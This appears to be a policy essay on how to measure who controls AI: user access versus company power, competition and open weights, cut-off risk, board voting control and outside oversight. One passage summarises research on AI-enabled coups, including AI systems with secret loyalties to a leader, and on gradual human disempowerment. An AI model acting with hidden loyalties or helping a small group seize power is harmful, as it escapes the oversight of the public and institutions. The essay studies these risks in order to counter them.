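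Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. This suggests that tracking how much revenue a company gave up for its mission, and in which cases it chose the revenue instead, would be better than listing its successes. Most activities in a typical benefit report also help sell the product, so they reveal little about what the company would do if its mission and revenue conflicted.

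### Does wide access prevent concentration of power?

Altman and Pachocki argue that access to AI matters because concentrated power makes societies fragile and widely shared power makes them resilient. They compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. Access to electricity transformed people's lives but gave them no control over the companies that supplied it. They gained some control through public commissions that regulated prices and, from the 1930s, through cooperatives that rural customers owned. Altman and Pachocki also list affordability, open ecosystems and public oversight as reasons power might stay spread out, so they don't claim that access is enough by itself.

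A billion people can use an AI model and still have little influence over the company that makes it. The company decides what the model will refuse to do, what it costs and which countries can have it. A user who leaves in protest gives up a useful assistant and barely affects the company. The company also keeps its strongest models to itself for months and can use them for its own purposes.

There is a good case on the other side. Several companies have models of similar ability, and a dissatisfied user can switch within minutes, so no company can raise its prices or degrade its service very far. The rapid fall in the price of a given capability is strong evidence that this competition works. Open-weight models limit what the closed developers can do together, because the open models are only a few months behind and nobody can withdraw them. People who use AI can also find out more, organize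 better and check what the powerful tell them. For example, a local newspaper with good AI agents could go through a council's accounts in an afternoon.

Open weights don't remove dependence entirely, because running the models takes hardware and engineers. Sharp and colleagues point out that users of a hosted model need neither, but depend on the provider for access and updates. A small charity may be able to do more with the hosted model but have more control with the open one.

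Much of the disagreement stems from different views about where an AI company's power comes from. Competition seriously limits power that depends on people needing the company's product, because they can get it elsewhere. But the number of customers hardly matters if the power comes from what the company can do with AI directly, such as research, hacking or persuasion. A company could lose half its users to a competitor and still gain this direct kind of power by using the freed chips to run its own agents.

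Anyone who seizes a country by force has always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group could do without them if AI systems can do their work. The paper identifies three main risks: AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that help in seizing power. Wide access to chatbots would do little about the first two. It could help with the third, but the paper more specifically recommends giving strong AI to several institutions that can check one another, so that no single office or company has a decisive advantage.

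People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, much as some governments that live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens. This could happen even if everyone had an excellent AI assistant, because the assistant would help its user compete with other people but wouldn't restore the bargaining power people had when institutions needed their work.

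The main objection to both arguments is that people would have to let the predicted outcomes happen. While voters still have influence, they could pass laws to prevent those outcomes, and AI could help them see the danger in time. Their success depends partly on someone noticing the change, and counts of users would not reveal it.

### Measures closer to power

Five measures would come closer to showing who controls AI.

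| Measure | A number for it | Data today |
|---|---|---|
| AI work directed by the largest actor | Its share of all compute, excluding what its customers direct | Rough estimates |
| Ability to switch supplier | Time and money needed to restore the same service elsewhere | Test scores, but almost no trials |
| Power to cut off access | Share of a country's AI use that one actor could stop | Possible to estimate for a few countries |
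| Voting control | Who can appoint and dismiss a majority of directors | Charters and securities filings |
| Outside oversight | Which decisions an outsider can inspect or block | Scattered disclosures |

OpenAI had roughly 9% of the world's AI compute in late 2025 and used about half of it for research and training, so the company itself directed something like 4% or 5% of the total, which is far from a monopoly. But this figure measures only the quantity of chips, so it would understate the power of a company whose internal models were much better than everyone else's. OpenAI also plans to have AI do much of its research, which could raise the share it directs itself even if the number of ChatGPT users stayed the same.

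The harm from a cut-off depends on how easily users can switch to another supplier. Imagine a country where 60% of AI use goes through ChatGPT, 25% through Gemini, 10% through Claude and 5% through an open-weight model on local servers. OpenAI could stop 60% of the country's AI use overnight, but most of it would return within a month if the other companies had room for new customers. The US government could stop 95%, because all three companies are American. If the local servers could handle only twice their usual load, 90% would still be missing a month later. A useful measure should therefore give the loss after a day and after a month. Hospitals and ministries could measure their own losses in drills, by switching off their main supplier for a day and recording what stops working.

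Voting control needs its own measure because shares of votes can be a poor guide to power. If two owners have 49% of the votes each and a third has 2%, any two of them make a majority, so all three have equal power. If one owner has 51% and another has 49%, the first decides everything. The HHI is nearly the same in both cases, at 0.48 and 0.50. Companies can also separate control from ownership. For example, a foundation controls OpenAI but owns about a quarter of the business. ABC News notes that the public benefit form gives a company's board more power than its shareholders would usually like. The rules for choosing an AI developer's directors are therefore more informative about who controls it than the list of its owners.

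Who can demand an outside review, and what happens afterwards, matters more than the number of reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, chooses some of its directors and contributed a closing commentary to the *Public Benefit Report*. The trust can also request an external review of Anthropic's risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that it had not done so as of August 2026 and thought it should next time. This right would therefore count in a measure of the trust's formal powers but not in a measure of how often it uses them. Both measures are worth publishing, because an unused power may still deter bad decisions.

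The public seems to want more than voluntary arrangements. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 47% ranked legal liability for harm among the best ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity. Liability would give people outside the companies some power that doesn't depend on owning shares or being a customer. Its extent would be fairly easy to measure from court records, by looking at how many people sued, how many won and whether the companies changed anything as a result.
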